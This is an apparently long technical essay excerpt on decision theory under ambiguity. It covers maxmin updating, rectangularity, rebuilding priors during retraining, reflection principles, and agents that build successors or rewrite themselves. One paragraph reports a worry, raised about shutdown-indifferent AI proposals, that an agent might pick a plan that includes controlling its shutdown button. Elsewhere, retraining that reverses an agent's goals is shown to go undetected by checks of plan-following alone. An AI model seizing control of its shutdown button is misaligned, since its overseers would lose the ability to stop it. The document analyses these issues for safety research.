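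Marinacci and colleagues prove that if the agent also likes hedging, in the sense of Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion, its preferences must be variational. They extend the main result to agents that learn, with a separate equation after each history of shocks. An economist who wants recursive preferences in which ambiguity aversion declines with wealth must give up monotonicity. That may be reasonable, since monotonicity here concerns total discounted utility and so rules out caring about when good and bad outcomes occur.

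### Unanimity and caution

The rules so far rank every pair of acts. Truman Bewley's unanimity rule ranks f at least as high as g only if

E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in P.

The unanimity rule prefers one act to another only when every prior favours it. It leaves red and blue unranked because the priors disagree, but it is consistent under every schedule with any set of priors. This is because an agent with any one of the priors would be consistent. So if acts f and g differ only within an event E, the priors all favour f beforehand exactly when their updates all favour f after E.

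*Dynamic objective and subjective rationality* (Faro and Lefort, 2019) uses this rule to justify prior-by-prior updating for a maxmin agent. The agent has an "objective" ranking by unanimity, which it could defend to others, and a complete "subjective" ranking, which it uses when it has to choose. Two axioms connect the agent's current objective ranking with its subjective ranking after it learns E.

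- If replacing g by f within E is objectively at least as good as g now, the agent finds f at least as good as g after E.
- If replacing a sure outcome x by f within E is not objectively at least as good as x now, the agent finds x at least as good as f after E.

The second axiom expresses caution, since the agent takes the sure thing unless the alternative is at least as good under every prior. Suppose the agent learns "not green" and must choose between a bet on red and a sure payment of c. Every updated prior gives red a probability of at least 2/5, so the first axiom favours the bet when c is at most 2/5. For any higher c, the bet is worse than the payment under some updated prior, so the second axiom favours the payment. The bet is therefore worth 2/5, its lowest conditional expected utility. The same argument works for any act, so the agent maximises the minimum expected utility over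 the prior-by-prior updates. Faro and Lefort assume only that the later subjective ranking is complete, transitive, continuous and not trivial, and they derive its maxmin form.

The derivation also shows that the reversal comes from caution. The objective ranking never reverses, and it does not rank red-or-green against blue-or-green either before or after the message, so caution decides both times. Before the message, it favours blue-or-green, which is worth 2/3 under every prior. After "not green", the value of that bet varies across priors, and the preference reverses. Faro and Lefort accept this and argue that an agent whose real preferences are incomplete need not be dynamically consistent when it has to choose. Their argument supports prior-by-prior updating for someone who already finds the caution reasonable, but it gives no independent reason to be cautious in this way after the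 message.

### Permissible options and whole plans

An agent can also stop short of completing its preferences and choose any option that passes a test. Two tests are common.

- Maximality, the permissive rule that Bradley and Steele favour, permits f unless some available g has E_p[u(g)] > E_p[u(f)] for every p in P.
- E-admissibility permits f if, for at least one p in P, E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every available g.

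E-admissibility is stricter than maximality. When the agent can bet on blue, bet on green or take a sure 1/4, maximality permits the sure 1/4 because neither bet beats it under every prior, but E-admissibility forbids it because it is not the best option under any prior.

Both tests permit Ellsberg's choices without requiring them, and neither forces a reversal in the urn. But a series of permissible choices can leave the agent worse off. Suppose the agent holds the bet on red, and a trader offers to exchange it for the bet on blue. Later the trader offers to change it back for a fee of 1/20. The first exchange is permissible because b may be above 1/3, and the second because b may be below 0.28. An agent that accepts both ends up with its original bet minus the fee.

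The same problem can arise without a trader, when the agent receives a message. In the earlier example of dilation, the agent hears whether two coins match and then chooses between a bet on the fair coin and a sure 0.4. Both tests permit the sure 0.4 after either message, because the bet can then be worth anything from 0 to 1, depending on the prior. But under every prior, planning to take 0.4 whichever message it hears is worse than planning to bet whichever message it hears, which is worth 1/2.

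In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proposes that the agent choose among whole plans. At each point, it picks a plan that is still available and acceptable, and that was not worse than any other such plan at any earlier point. In the trader's case, the plan of exchanging twice was worse from the start than keeping the bet on red, so an agent that has accepted blue refuses to change back. This refusal does not go against its present preferences, because it does not rank blue against red minus the fee. Petersen proves that agents following this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain, and that ordinary backward induction with a slightly stronger form of maximality does not guarantee this.

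Petersen's theorems assume precise probabilities, so the gaps in the agent's preferences come from its values. The basic idea also works for sets of priors. A maximal plan stays maximal, because if every updated prior favoured changing the rest of the plan, every original prior would have favoured the changed plan from the start.

The agent may still have to stick to the plan it picked. In the coin example, taking 0.4 after a match and betting after a mismatch is an acceptable plan, and so is the reverse. An agent that chose afresh after each message could follow the first plan after a match and the second after a mismatch, and end up taking 0.4 both times. To avoid this, its choice after a match must depend on what it would have done after a mismatch, so its choices violate consequentialism even though the unanimity ranking satisfies it.

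A critic in the discussion of Petersen's post made the related objection that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. The post was originally meant to support Elliott Thornley's proposal for AI agents that have no preference about when someone shuts them down, and the critic feared that such an agent might settle on a plan that includes controlling the shutdown button. Petersen replied that picking one of several acceptable plans does not reveal a preference for it, since the agent might pick another if it faced the same choice again. He added that Thornley's proposal has further conditions to prevent interference with the button. Petersen is right about preferences, but within a single sequence of choices this agent would behave much like a resolute one.

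Peden and colleagues raise two more difficulties for rules that judge whole sequences. First, the agent must remember its earlier choices, whereas a Bayesian can avoid sure losses even after forgetting them. In the trader's case, an agent that forgot it once held red would see no reason to refuse the second exchange. Second, they cite Peter Hammond's argument that an agent that cares about its past choices could include them in the outcomes it has preferences about. Hammond has further arguments that lead from there towards standard Bayesianism. Peden and colleagues allow that defenders of these rules may resist those arguments, but ask them to say which step they reject.

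The table compares the rules. "Both" in the last column means that the agent can have both of Ellsberg's preferences when it will learn whether the ball is green.

| Rule | Dynamic consistency | Consequentialism | Sensitivity to ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Yes, if Bayes' rule updates the weights | Yes | None |
| Smooth, Bayesian updating | Only in special cases, mainly with exponential φ | Yes | Both |
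| Smooth, recursive | Yes, for its schedule | Yes | Some, but not both |
| Smooth, Hanany and Klibanoff's rule | For the chosen plan only | No | Both |
| Alpha-maxmin, prior-by-prior updating | Not in general for α between 0 and 1, even with a rectangular set | Yes | Both, if α > 1/2 |
| Alpha-maxmin, recursive | Yes, for its schedule | Yes | Some, but not both |
| Variational | Yes, if the penalty adds up across steps | Yes | Some, but not both if consistent |
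| Unanimity | Yes, for every schedule | Yes | Leaves Ellsberg's pairs unranked |
| Maximality or E-admissibility, one choice at a time | No, the choices can add up to a plan that is worse under every prior | Yes | Permits both, requires neither |
| Maximality over whole plans | Yes, if the agent keeps to one plan | Not for choices | Permits both, requires neither |

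## Retraining as a change of beliefs

So far, the agent has only learned things that it knew it might learn. Retraining can show the agent data, but it can also replace its set of priors, introduce possibilities that it had never considered, or change its utility function. A single training run may do several of these at once. The table gives conditions under which the agent's earlier and later preferences agree.

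| What retraining does | Agent with one prior | Maxmin agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies data whose possible contents the agent foresaw | It updates by Bayes' rule | It updates prior by prior, and its set is rectangular for the data |
| Rebuilds the beliefs afresh | The new prior equals the Bayesian update of the old one | The new set equals the prior-by-prior update of the old one, and the old set is rectangular for the data |
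| Adds new states | The old states keep their relative probabilities | They keep them within every prior, and the new states have the same range of probabilities whichever old prior one starts from |
| Changes the utility function | Only the zero and the unit change | Only the zero and the unit change |

These conditions concern agents described by a utility function and a set of priors. No one knows whether trained neural networks have anything like a set of priors, so the results apply to a real system only if that description fits it.

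### Data that the agent foresaw

If each state pairs the facts with a training result, such as a blue ball with a particular outcome, then training is an ordinary message. An agent with one prior over these pairs stays consistent only if training updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

Sometimes the possible results alone show that a training process cannot be Bayesian. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) cites a test by Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv. Some signal can explain the change in belief if the prior is a weighted average of all the possible later beliefs, each with positive weight. Suppose an agent gives blue a probability of 1/4, and training will leave it at either 1/10 or 2/5. A signal that produces each result half the time would explain this. If training will leave it at 3/10 or 2/5, no signal can, because both are above 1/4. In that case, the agent would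 sell a bet on blue for 0.26 today and buy it back for 0.29 after training, losing 0.03 whatever happens.

A change that looks wrong for the official data may still be Bayesian from the agent's point of view. Noor and Yang describe an agent that trusts the stated source of a signal only to a degree τ, and otherwise thinks the signal came from some other source. If the stated source gives the signal s the probability σ(s | ω) in state ω, and the other source gives it ρ(s | ω), the agent applies Bayes' rule with the likelihood

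τ · σ(s | ω) + (1 − τ) · ρ(s | ω).

Suppose the training data include a report about the drawn ball, which reads "blue" with probability 0.8 if the ball is blue and 0.2 if it is not. If the report reads "blue" and the agent fully trusts it, the agent's probability for blue rises from 1/4 to 0.57. If τ is 1/2 and the other source would produce "blue" half the time regardless, it rises only to 0.38. If the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 were ten times smaller, the trusting agent would still reach 0.57, but the distrustful agent would reach only 0.27. Noor and Yang show that this sensitivity to the report's rarity distinguishes distrust from full Bayesian trust. The distrustful agent will carry out its plan if it already had the same doubts when it made the plan.

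A maxmin agent can break its plan even if training applies Bayes' rule perfectly to every prior, and even if the data are uninformative. Suppose that the training result includes the toss of a fair coin, and that the agent will then bet on blue, bet on green or take a sure 1/4. Before the toss, its best plan is to bet on blue after heads and on green after tails, which wins with probability 1/3 under every prior. If the coin lands heads, the agent's probabilities for the colours don't change, because the toss is independent of the ball. But the toss no longer hedges between blue and green, so the bet on blue is now worth only 1/6, its probability of winning under the worst prior, and the agent takes the sure 1/4.

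The set of priors over pairs of tosses and colours is not rectangular, because each prior gives blue the same probability after heads as after tails. Its rectangular hull also contains priors under which blue has probability 1/6 after heads and 1/2 after tails. An agent that uses the hull values the original plan at 1/6 and plans from the start to take the sure 1/4. This enlargement is milder than the one needed for the message about green. Averaged over the toss, blue still has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, so every bet on colour alone keeps its old value, including the bet on red, which is still worth 1/3.

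Lim (2026), in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*, turns this difference into a general condition. A statistician has a set of priors over a parameter and will observe data. The statistician can choose a complete plan in advance by its worst-case expected loss, or wait for the data and choose by the worst case over the updated priors. Waiting gives the same choices as planning in advance with the rectangular hull. Lim asks when the hull leaves beliefs about the parameter itself unchanged, assuming that all the priors agree on how likely each possible data set is.

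Two parameter values belong to the same group if the data cannot tell them apart. The hull leaves the original beliefs intact exactly when the priors agree on the probability of each group and the distribution within a group can be any member of some set, whatever the distributions within the other groups. Lim calls this structure partially identified ambiguity. It is equivalent to what Lim calls Aumann plausibility, which means that the average of the possible updated sets, weighted by the probability of the data, equals the original set. For a single prior, this reduces to the fact that a Bayesian's expected posterior is its prior.

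In the urn example, a report on whether the ball is red meets the condition. Suppose the report is correct 90 percent of the time. Every prior gives the report "red" a probability of 11/30. The lowest probability of blue is 1/22 after "red" and 9/38 after "not red". Weighted by the probabilities of the two reports, these average 11/30 · 1/22 + 19/30 · 9/38 = 1/6, the original minimum. A report on whether the ball is green does not meet the condition, because the priors give "green" different probabilities.

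Lim also gives a case in which all the priors assign the same probabilities to the data but the condition fails. An official must approve or reject a policy. Its effect in a study was −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the official's own region is within 1 of that. The data indicate the sign of the study effect with 90 percent accuracy. The regional effect averages 0 under each of the official's priors, so always approving the policy is worth 0. After bad news, the regional effect is −3 or 3 under the worst prior, for an expected effect of −2.4. After good news, it is −1 or 1 under the worst prior, for an expected effect of 0.8. Under the hull, which combines these two cases, always approving is worth −0.8 instead of 0.

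Lim concludes that statisticians should wait for the data and then choose only under partially identified ambiguity. This is good advice about which beliefs to avoid importing, but it does not guarantee consistency, since the coin toss meets the condition and the later choice still departs from the plan. In practice, statisticians should describe ambiguity group by group, for example by allowing all distributions within some relative entropy of a reference distribution inside each group, instead of using one ball around the whole prior. The structure also has to fit the order in which the statistician learns things. Lim notes that if every parameter value could produce every data set, no set with more than one prior over the parameter is rectangular both for learning the data first and for learning the parameter first.

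### Rebuilding the set of priors

Exact updating can also leave a maxmin agent unable to learn. Suppose its set of priors includes one that is certain the urn holds 15 blue balls, one that is certain it holds 45, and everything in between. A prior that is certain of the urn's composition never changes, so even after the agent watches a thousand draws, with each ball returned to the urn, its probability that the next ball is blue still ranges from 1/6 to 1/2. Philosophers call this belief inertia. Belief inertia gives a designer a reason to discard the updated set and build a new one around the latest estimate.

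The cost of doing so is the subject of a paper by Yanç (2026), in *The Price of Relearning*. The paper's opening example has two states, H and L, and an agent whose probability for H ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent will see a signal that is positive with probability 0.8 in H and 0.2 in L. After a positive signal, Bayes' rule turns the two ends of the range into

0.8 · 0.3 / (0.8 · 0.3 + 0.2 · 0.7) ≈ 0.632

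0.8 · 0.7 / (0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3) ≈ 0.903.

The agent can then take a sure 0.3 or a bet that pays 1 in H and −1 in L. If H has probability p, the bet is worth 2p − 1, which is 0.263 in the worst case, so the earlier self plans to take the sure 0.3. The later self replaces the earlier self's range with one from 0.7 to 0.9, centered on 0.8, which is the central prior of 1/2 after updating by Bayes' rule. The bet is now worth 0.4 in the worst case, so the later self takes it.

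The central estimate is correct by Bayes' rule, so an agent with only that estimate would have no conflict. The conflict comes from the width of the range, which is easiest to see in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). A positive signal adds log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, to the log-odds of every prior, so the range shifts but keeps its width of 1.69. The rebuilt range is only 1.35 wide.

Yanç's compatibility condition requires that rebuilding and updating give the same set. Let Φ_t(p) be the set that the designer's rule builds at date t around a central distribution p, and let B be the Bayesian update on the new data. The rule is compatible if

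Φ_{t+1}( B(p) ) = { B(q) : q in Φ_t(p) }.

If this holds for every centre and all possible data, the set must keep the same shape and size around its centre at every date, with distances measured in log-odds or their equivalent for more than two states. A rule that uses a ball around its estimate must therefore keep the radius fixed. If the data can be arbitrarily weak but can distinguish only some states from one another, the shape and size may differ between two centres, but only if no data could move the agent from one to the other.

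Rules that satisfy the condition limit how the agent can become more certain. Strong evidence for H still pushes both ends of the range towards 1, which brings them together. But 50 positive and 50 negative signals cancel, which returns the agent to 0.3 to 0.7. Yanç proves that if the data are rich enough, a compatible rule whose sets shrink to a single distribution with no probability at 0 or 1 must have used single priors all along. A designer who wants ambiguity to fade in this way as data accumulate must therefore accept some inconsistency. The proof needs arbitrarily weak evidence, so it does not cover an experiment with only one kind of signal of fixed strength.

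Yanç defines the Price of Relearning as the value of the best plan the initial self could have committed to, minus the value of what the later selves will actually do, with both values calculated from the initial self's set. After the positive signal in the example, it is 0.3 − 0.263 = 0.037. In general, the loss in one choice is at most 2D, where D is the largest gap between the maxmin values that the inherited and rebuilt sets give to any one act with payoffs between −1 and 1. This is because moving from the inherited set to the rebuilt one changes the value of each set's best act by at most D, and under the rebuilt set, its own best act is worth at least as much as the other. Here D is 0.137, so the bound is 0.274.

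The loss is often zero. If the sure payment were 0.6 instead of 0.3, its value under the inherited set would exceed the alternative's by 0.337. This is more than 2D, so no rebuilt set within distance D of the inherited one could change the choice. For continuous choices such as setting a price, under suitable smoothness conditions, the loss shrinks with the square of the discrepancy between the two selves, so small discrepancies cause very little loss.

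The conflict can arise even when the set is rectangular. Rectangularity makes a set consistent with its own later updates, but a designer can replace it with another rectangular set that differs from those updates. In the example, only the state remains to be learned after the signal, so the inherited and rebuilt sets are both rectangular from then on.

Yanç makes the initial set rectangular before measuring the price, to separate the effect of rebuilding from reversals like the one in the urn. This choice can change which method of retraining does better. Suppose that after a negative signal the agent may bet on L on the same terms. The plan of always betting on the state that the signal favours is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 under every prior from 0.3 to 0.7. An agent that updates prior by prior abandons this plan, because after either signal the bet is worth only 0.263 at worst and the agent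 takes the sure 0.3. An agent that rebuilds its range as 0.7 to 0.9 for the favoured state carries the plan out. Under the original set, the agent loses 0.3 by exact Bayesian retraining and nothing by rebuilding. Under the rectangular version of that set, the sure 0.3 was best from the start, and the agent loses 0.037 by rebuilding. Yanç says that the price is measured against the self that made the plan and does not imply that this self was wiser.

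With more than two dates, an agent that plans around its later choices must also track how each of its selves will judge the others. The self at date 1 predicts what the self at date 2 will do, but evaluates that choice using an updated version of its own set. Yanç constructs two three-date problems that have the same updates of the initial set and the same sets in use at each date, and differ only in how the middle self judges the last choice. The loss is 1/2 in one and zero in the other. An algorithm can calculate the loss in polynomial time when the rewards are given and the probability models are listed explicitly, but finding the worst loss over a family of possible rewards is NP-hard.

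A designer can repair the rule by choosing one shape and keeping it. If the designer wants different shapes at different dates, Yanç shows that the closest compatible shape, in a least-squares sense, is their weighted average. In the example, an equal-weight average of the two ranges' endpoints in log-odds gives an initial range from 0.333 to 0.696. Bayes' rule turns this into 0.667 to 0.902 after the positive signal. The bet is then worth 0.333, so the earlier self plans to take it and the later self takes it. However, the earlier self has to start with a narrower range than it wanted.

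Rebuilding can also make an agent too cautious. Yanç considers a shop that is unsure how strongly demand responds to price and guards against all values within a fixed number of standard deviations of its estimate. If the standard deviation halves, the inherited range shrinks to a quarter of its width because data pull the candidate estimates together. The rebuilt range shrinks only to half. This wider range leads the shop to charge a lower price, which in this model reveals less about demand, so the shop stays uncertain for longer.

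Yanç estimated the size of the effect using sales records for three brands of orange juice at 83 stores. The rebuilt ranges were typically 1.63 to 2.22 times as wide as the inherited ones, and in simulations over 20 periods the rebuilding shop earned less with all three brands. These figures show the size of the effect only in a model fitted to real sales, because the stores themselves never used either rule.

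### States that the agent had not conceived

Retraining may also introduce a possibility that the agent's states left out. Suppose the agent discovers that the urn may contain yellow balls. No prior over red, blue and green assigns a probability to yellow, so Bayes' rule cannot determine the agent's new beliefs.

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule called reverse Bayesianism. When Bayes' rule eliminates a state, the ratios between the probabilities of the remaining states stay the same. Reverse Bayesianism requires the ratios between the probabilities of the existing states to stay the same when a new state is added. If an agent assigned probabilities of 1/3 to red, 1/4 to blue and 5/12 to green, and now assigns 1/5 to yellow, it should lower red to 4/15, blue to 1/5 and green to 1/3. If the agent instead learns to distinguish light blue from dark blue,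 the combined probability of the two shades should keep blue's old ratio to the other colours. The rule does not determine how much probability yellow should get or how to divide blue's probability between its shades.

The earlier self had no preferences about yellow, so the two selves can agree only when comparing bets that pay the same amount on it. For an agent with a single prior, reverse Bayesianism guarantees this agreement, by reversing the argument that makes Bayes' rule consistent. But applying it requires first deciding what the old bets pay on yellow. Before the discovery, "blue or green" and "not red" described the same bet, worth 2/3 to the maxmin agent. Suppose yellow now has a probability between 0 and 1/4, whatever the ratio of the other colours. "Blue or green" is then worth 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2, while "not red" still wins with a probability of at least 2/3. An earlier plan to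 take the bet that was worth 2/3 therefore no longer identifies a single act.

Adam Dominiak and Gerelt Tserenjigmid later extended reverse Bayesianism to ambiguity. In their basic model, an expected utility maximiser becomes a maxmin agent when it discovers new states. The old states keep their relative likelihoods and remain unambiguous, but the new ones may be ambiguous. For example, suppose an agent gives each of three colours, including red, a probability of 1/3. After discovering yellow and purple, it might give each old colour 1/4 and leave open how the remaining 1/4 is divided between the new ones. It would then value a bet on red at 1/4 and a bet on yellow at 0. In this model, ambiguity aversion is a preference for betting on familiar possibilities over newly discovered ones. They also extend the model to agents that have a set of priors from the start.

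Keeping the old ratios within every prior does not ensure agreement for such an agent. Suppose the agent comes to think that someone used yellow balls to make up for a shortage of blue ones. Its new set of priors contains two distributions and all weighted averages of the two.

| Distribution | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many yellow balls | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| No yellow balls | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |

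Conditioning these distributions on the ball not being yellow gives exactly the original set, with blue between 1/6 and 1/2. But if bets pay nothing on yellow, a bet on blue or green is now worth 1/3 and a bet on red or green is worth 5/12, which reverses their original order. This happens because the priors again differ on how likely the new state is, with yellow most likely where blue is least likely. If the probability of yellow had the same range for every old prior, every such bet would be worth less, but their order would stay the same. This condition is again rectangularity, with "yellow" and "not yellow" as the messages.

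The order in which the agent receives data and new ideas can also matter. Suppose it gives any new hypothesis a probability between 0.1 and 0.5, and the new hypothesis is that half the balls are yellow. It sees two draws, neither of them yellow. If it already had the hypothesis, Bayes' rule lowers the range to between 0.03 and 0.2. If it thinks of the hypothesis after the draws, the range stays at 0.1 to 0.5 unless the agent updates on the earlier draws. This fault is easy to correct, and an agent with a single prior can have it too. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, argues that belief inertia can make the beliefs of agents with sets of priors depend on the order, and finds this hard to accept. An agent whose beliefs depend on the order may reject a plan even after receiving all the evidence and ideas that the plan took into account.

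### A new utility function

If retraining changes more than the zero and unit of the agent's utility function, the agent will rank some lotteries with known odds differently than before, whatever its set of priors. Suppose its utility was proportional to money, with 100 euros worth 1, and retraining replaces that utility with its square root. After "not green", the agent used to prefer a bet on red-or-green for 100 euros, which it valued at 0.4, to a sure 30 euros, which it valued at 0.3. It still values the bet at 0.4 but now values the 30 euros at 0.55, so it takes the 30 euros. An agent with a single prior would have changed its mind for the same reason.

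If training reverses the utility function, the agent wants to lose its bets. This reverses every strict preference of an expected utility maximiser, but the maxmin agent in the urn example keeps both of its preferences, because they come from its dislike of unknown odds. It preferred red to blue when it wanted to win. A bet on red loses with probability 2/3, and a bet on blue may lose with a probability as low as 1/2, so it still prefers red. Blue-or-green loses with probability 1/3, and red-or-green may lose with a probability as low as 1/6, so it still prefers blue-or-green.

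Reversing an agent's goals can even make it follow a plan it would otherwise have abandoned. The original agent planned to take blue-or-green but switched to red-or-green after the message "not green". Suppose training reverses the agent's utility function just as the message arrives. The agent now prefers to lose, so it compares the chances of losing, which are at least 2/5 for blue-or-green and at least 1/3 for red-or-green, and takes blue-or-green as planned. An observer who checked only whether the agent followed its plan would conclude that training had not changed its preferences.

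An infra-Bayesian agent would also have to recalculate its added constants after its utility function changes, because it calculated them with the old function. It can do this only if it has kept its original priors.

### Deferring to the retrained self

An agent that expects to be retrained may ask whether to adopt the beliefs it will have afterwards. For an agent with one prior, philosophers answer with the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. If q(A) is the agent's later probability for A, the principle requires that

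P( A | q(A) = r ) = r.

An agent's current probability for A, conditional on its later giving A probability r, should be r. Molinari (2024) reviews the reasons for accepting this principle in *Deference Principles for Imprecise Credences*. Rachael Briggs proved that it holds if the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule on the true cell of a partition. Simon Huttegger showed, under a further assumption, that an agent expects a change of belief to lead to better decisions exactly when the agent satisfies a stronger version of the principle, which conditions on the whole later distribution. So an agent with one prior values training if and only if it trusts the beliefs that the training will produce. If it expects training to raise its probability for blue from 1/4 to 2/5 whatever the data, it has no reason to trust its later beliefs or to value the training.

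Roger White objected in 2010 that agents with sets of priors violate the idea behind reflection. In the earlier example of dilation, the agent knows that its probability for heads on the fair coin will widen from 1/2 to the range from 0 to 1, whether or not the coins match. If it should defer to its later self, it apparently should adopt that range now. The usual reply, which Molinari endorses, is that the range for one proposition does not capture the agent's whole attitude. After a match, the agent will be certain that both coins landed the same way, and after a mismatch it will be certain that they landed differently. It will therefore have a different set of distributions in each case, even though the range for heads is the same.

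Molinari therefore considers principles that use the whole set. Let Π be the agent's present set and Q its later one. Identity Reflection requires that

Π( · | Q = Γ ) = Γ

for every set Γ that Q might turn out to be. In the coin example, supposing that Q is the set that follows a match amounts to supposing that the coins match, and conditioning on that produces the same set. Molinari shows that this holds generally if the agent updates every prior on the true cell of a partition. Sarah Moss has complained that people can rarely state their opinions conditional on an entire future set. Her alternative, Pointwise Reflection, requires only that if the later range for A is S, the present range for A, given that fact, lies inside S. The coin example satisfies this too, since 1/2 lies between 0 and 1. Molinari proves that the pointwise principle is strictly weaker.

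For a maxmin agent, these principles do not imply that training is worth having. In the urn example, supposing that the later set is the one that follows "not green" is the same as supposing "not green", so Identity Reflection holds. Yet the agent would pay to avoid that message. Given what its later self will know, the agent agrees with all of that self's beliefs but disagrees with its choice. Huttegger's link between trusting later beliefs and valuing them for decisions therefore fails here.

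Rebuilding violates Identity Reflection itself. Molinari divides the principle into two parts, and rebuilding can violate either. Subset Reflection requires the present set, conditional on Q = Γ, to lie inside Γ, so that the present self accepts every judgement of its later self. Superset Reflection requires it to contain Γ, so that the present self makes no judgement that the later one lacks. In Yanç's example, the later range is 0.7 to 0.9 and the present range, given the positive signal, is 0.632 to 0.903. Subset Reflection fails because the later self is sure that H has a probability of at least 0.7, a conclusion the earlier self does not draw from the signal. In the pricing model, Superset Reflection fails instead. The rebuilt range is wider than the inherited one, so the later shop has given up conclusions that its data still support by its original standards.

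A failure of this kind does not always mean that the agent should distrust its later self. The process that narrows the range may use information the earlier self lacks, such as the record of how well earlier ranges performed. The agent can count this information as evidence if it can say in advance what the information might be, as with the long calculations that Kosoy considers. Reflection then requires the agent to adopt the narrower range, given that evidence. If the range narrows only because a rule shrinks it on schedule, the later self knows nothing that would justify its extra confidence, and the earlier self has no reason to defer.

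An agent needs a different reason to defer to a future self that has new concepts. An agent that has never thought of yellow cannot consider a future set that gives yellow a probability, so it cannot apply Identity Reflection. Beforehand, it can only judge the process that adds the concepts, for instance by asking whether earlier discoveries of this kind improved its predictions. Afterwards, it can still check whether the old states have kept their relative probabilities.

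When retraining changes an agent's utility function, it calls for trust limited to beliefs, which are what the principles concern. A retrained self with new goals may be an excellent judge of the facts. If it is, the earlier self can reasonably adopt its probabilities and still not want it to make the choice.

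## Whether a maxmin agent would rewrite itself

Retraining changes an agent from outside, but an agent that can rewrite its own program or build a successor to act in its place makes the change itself. It judges the change beforehand by its current utility function and set of priors. In the urn example, the maxmin agent has a reason to rewrite itself or build a successor before it learns whether the ball is green, because its later self would otherwise abandon the plan.

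### Choosing a successor as choosing a policy

A policy specifies what to do after each possible message. If an agent cares only about what its successor does, rather than its internal workings, choosing a successor amounts to choosing a policy. A policy is an act, so the agent values it at its lowest expected utility over the original set of priors.

Suppose green pays 1. The table compares some successors that the agent could build at time 0.

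| Successor | Bet after "not green" | Value at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin, updating prior by prior | Red | 1/2 |
| The same, if it can toss a coin | Red or blue, by a fair coin | 7/12 |
| Single prior with b = 1/6, Bayes' rule | Red | 1/2 |
| Single prior with b = 1/2, Bayes' rule | Blue | 2/3 |
| Original set with the infra-Bayesian update | Blue | 2/3 |
| Fixed instruction to bet on blue | Blue | 2/3 |

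The second row differs from the first because choosing between red and blue by a coin toss wins with probability 1/2 whichever of those colours the ball is, while a bet on red may win with a probability of only 2/5. Judged from time 0, tossing the coin wins with probability 5/6 − b/2, which is 7/12 at worst.

The agent would therefore give up as much as 1/6 to replace its later self, or as much as 1/12 if that later self can toss a coin. It is indifferent among the last three successors, which behave the same way. So its preferences determine how the successor behaves in this problem, but not which rule the successor uses.

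Under a strict definition of reflective stability, this indifference would make every rule unstable, since a list of instructions could replace any of them. It is more useful to test whether the agent wants its successor to behave as its own rule would. A maxmin agent with the original set of priors fails this test in the urn example. It passes if its set is rectangular for the message, because its later self will then carry out the best plan without being rewritten.

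### The least favourable prior

The Bayesian successor in the table illustrates a general result. Let U(π, p) be the expected utility of policy π under prior p, and let the available policies include every random mixture of other policies. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 then implies that

max over π of min over p in P of U(π, p) = min over p in P of max over π of U(π, p).

The left side is the most the agent can guarantee. The right side is the best an agent could do if it knew that p was the correct prior, minimised over p. A prior that achieves this minimum is called least favourable.

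Let π* be a policy that achieves the left side, let p* be a least favourable prior, and let v be the common value. The policy π* guarantees at least v under every prior, and no policy earns more than v under p*, so U(π*, p*) = v. Therefore π* is optimal for an expected utility maximiser with prior p*. If that maximiser updates by Bayes' rule, it will still find π* at least as good as any alternative after every message. So the maxmin agent can hand its plan to a successor with a single prior, provided the successor breaks ties in favour of π*.

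In the urn where green pays 1, an agent that knew b could expect to earn 1 − b by betting on red or 2/3 by betting on blue. The larger of these payoffs falls as b rises to 1/3 and then stays at 2/3. Every prior with b from 1/3 to 1/2 is therefore least favourable, and these are the same priors that support the plan in Hanany and Klibanoff's sense. A successor with b = 1/2 gives blue a probability of 3/5 after "not green" and bets on it. A successor with b = 1/3 finds red and blue equally good. If it chose red, it would guarantee an expected payoff of only 1/2 by the original agent's standard.

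If green pays nothing, the expected payoff is 1/3 from red and b from blue, so the least favourable priors are those with b of at most 1/3. The successor with b = 1/2 would bet on blue, even though the original agent values blue at 1/6 and red at 1/3. Only b = 1/3 is least favourable in both problems, and it makes red and blue tie in each. A single-prior successor that carries out both of Ellsberg's choices must therefore break ties by looking at what green would have paid. This violates consequentialism as much as an update rule that keeps the plan does.

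### What the theorem requires

The set of priors must be closed and convex, which the definition of maxmin ensures. The least favourable prior can lie in the middle of the set, so if an agent kept only the two extreme priors, its maxmin policy might not be optimal under either.

The policies must also include random mixtures. In the earlier choice between a bet on blue, a bet on green and a sure 1/4, if the agent has no coin, the two sides of the equation are 1/4 and 1/3. They become equal if the agent can toss a coin to choose between the two bets. Howard Raiffa made this point about Ellsberg's examples in 1961. Greinecker and Kuzmics recount it in *Limit Orders and Knightian Uncertainty* (2022) and connect it to David Pearce's 1984 lemma about finite two-player games. By this lemma, a strategy is a best reply to some belief about the opponent exactly when no random mixture of other strategies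 beats it against everything the opponent might do.

The timing of the coin toss also matters. If the agent tosses first, its unmodified later self will see the result and take the sure 1/4, as in the earlier example of retraining. The agent therefore has to build a successor that will follow the coin. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) describes the same difficulty in games. Harold Kuhn had proved that a player with perfect recall can replace one randomisation at the start with separate randomisations at each move and produce the same outcomes. For a maxmin player that updates prior by prior, the outcomes still match, but the separate randomisations may no longer be optimal when the player reaches them.

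Finally, the set of priors must not depend on the policy. If a predictor reads the successor's program and fills the urn accordingly, U(π, p) no longer describes the problem.

The result has a long history in statistics. Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, showed under weak conditions that a statistician can consider only procedures that are optimal for some prior, because for any other procedure, one of these does at least as well whatever the truth is. Kuzmics (2017), in *Abraham Wald's complete class theorem and Knightian uncertainty*, applied this to ambiguity and showed that someone who follows Wald's approach may have preferences that conflict with expected utility and still always choose as an expected utility maximiser could. This holds even for Wald's own rule of minimising the worst expected loss.

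### When the agent does not know what its successor will face

So far the agent has known which bets its successor would be offered. Suppose instead that green pays either 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, independently of the ball. The successor will learn which amount applies before it bets. The agent now has four deterministic policies.

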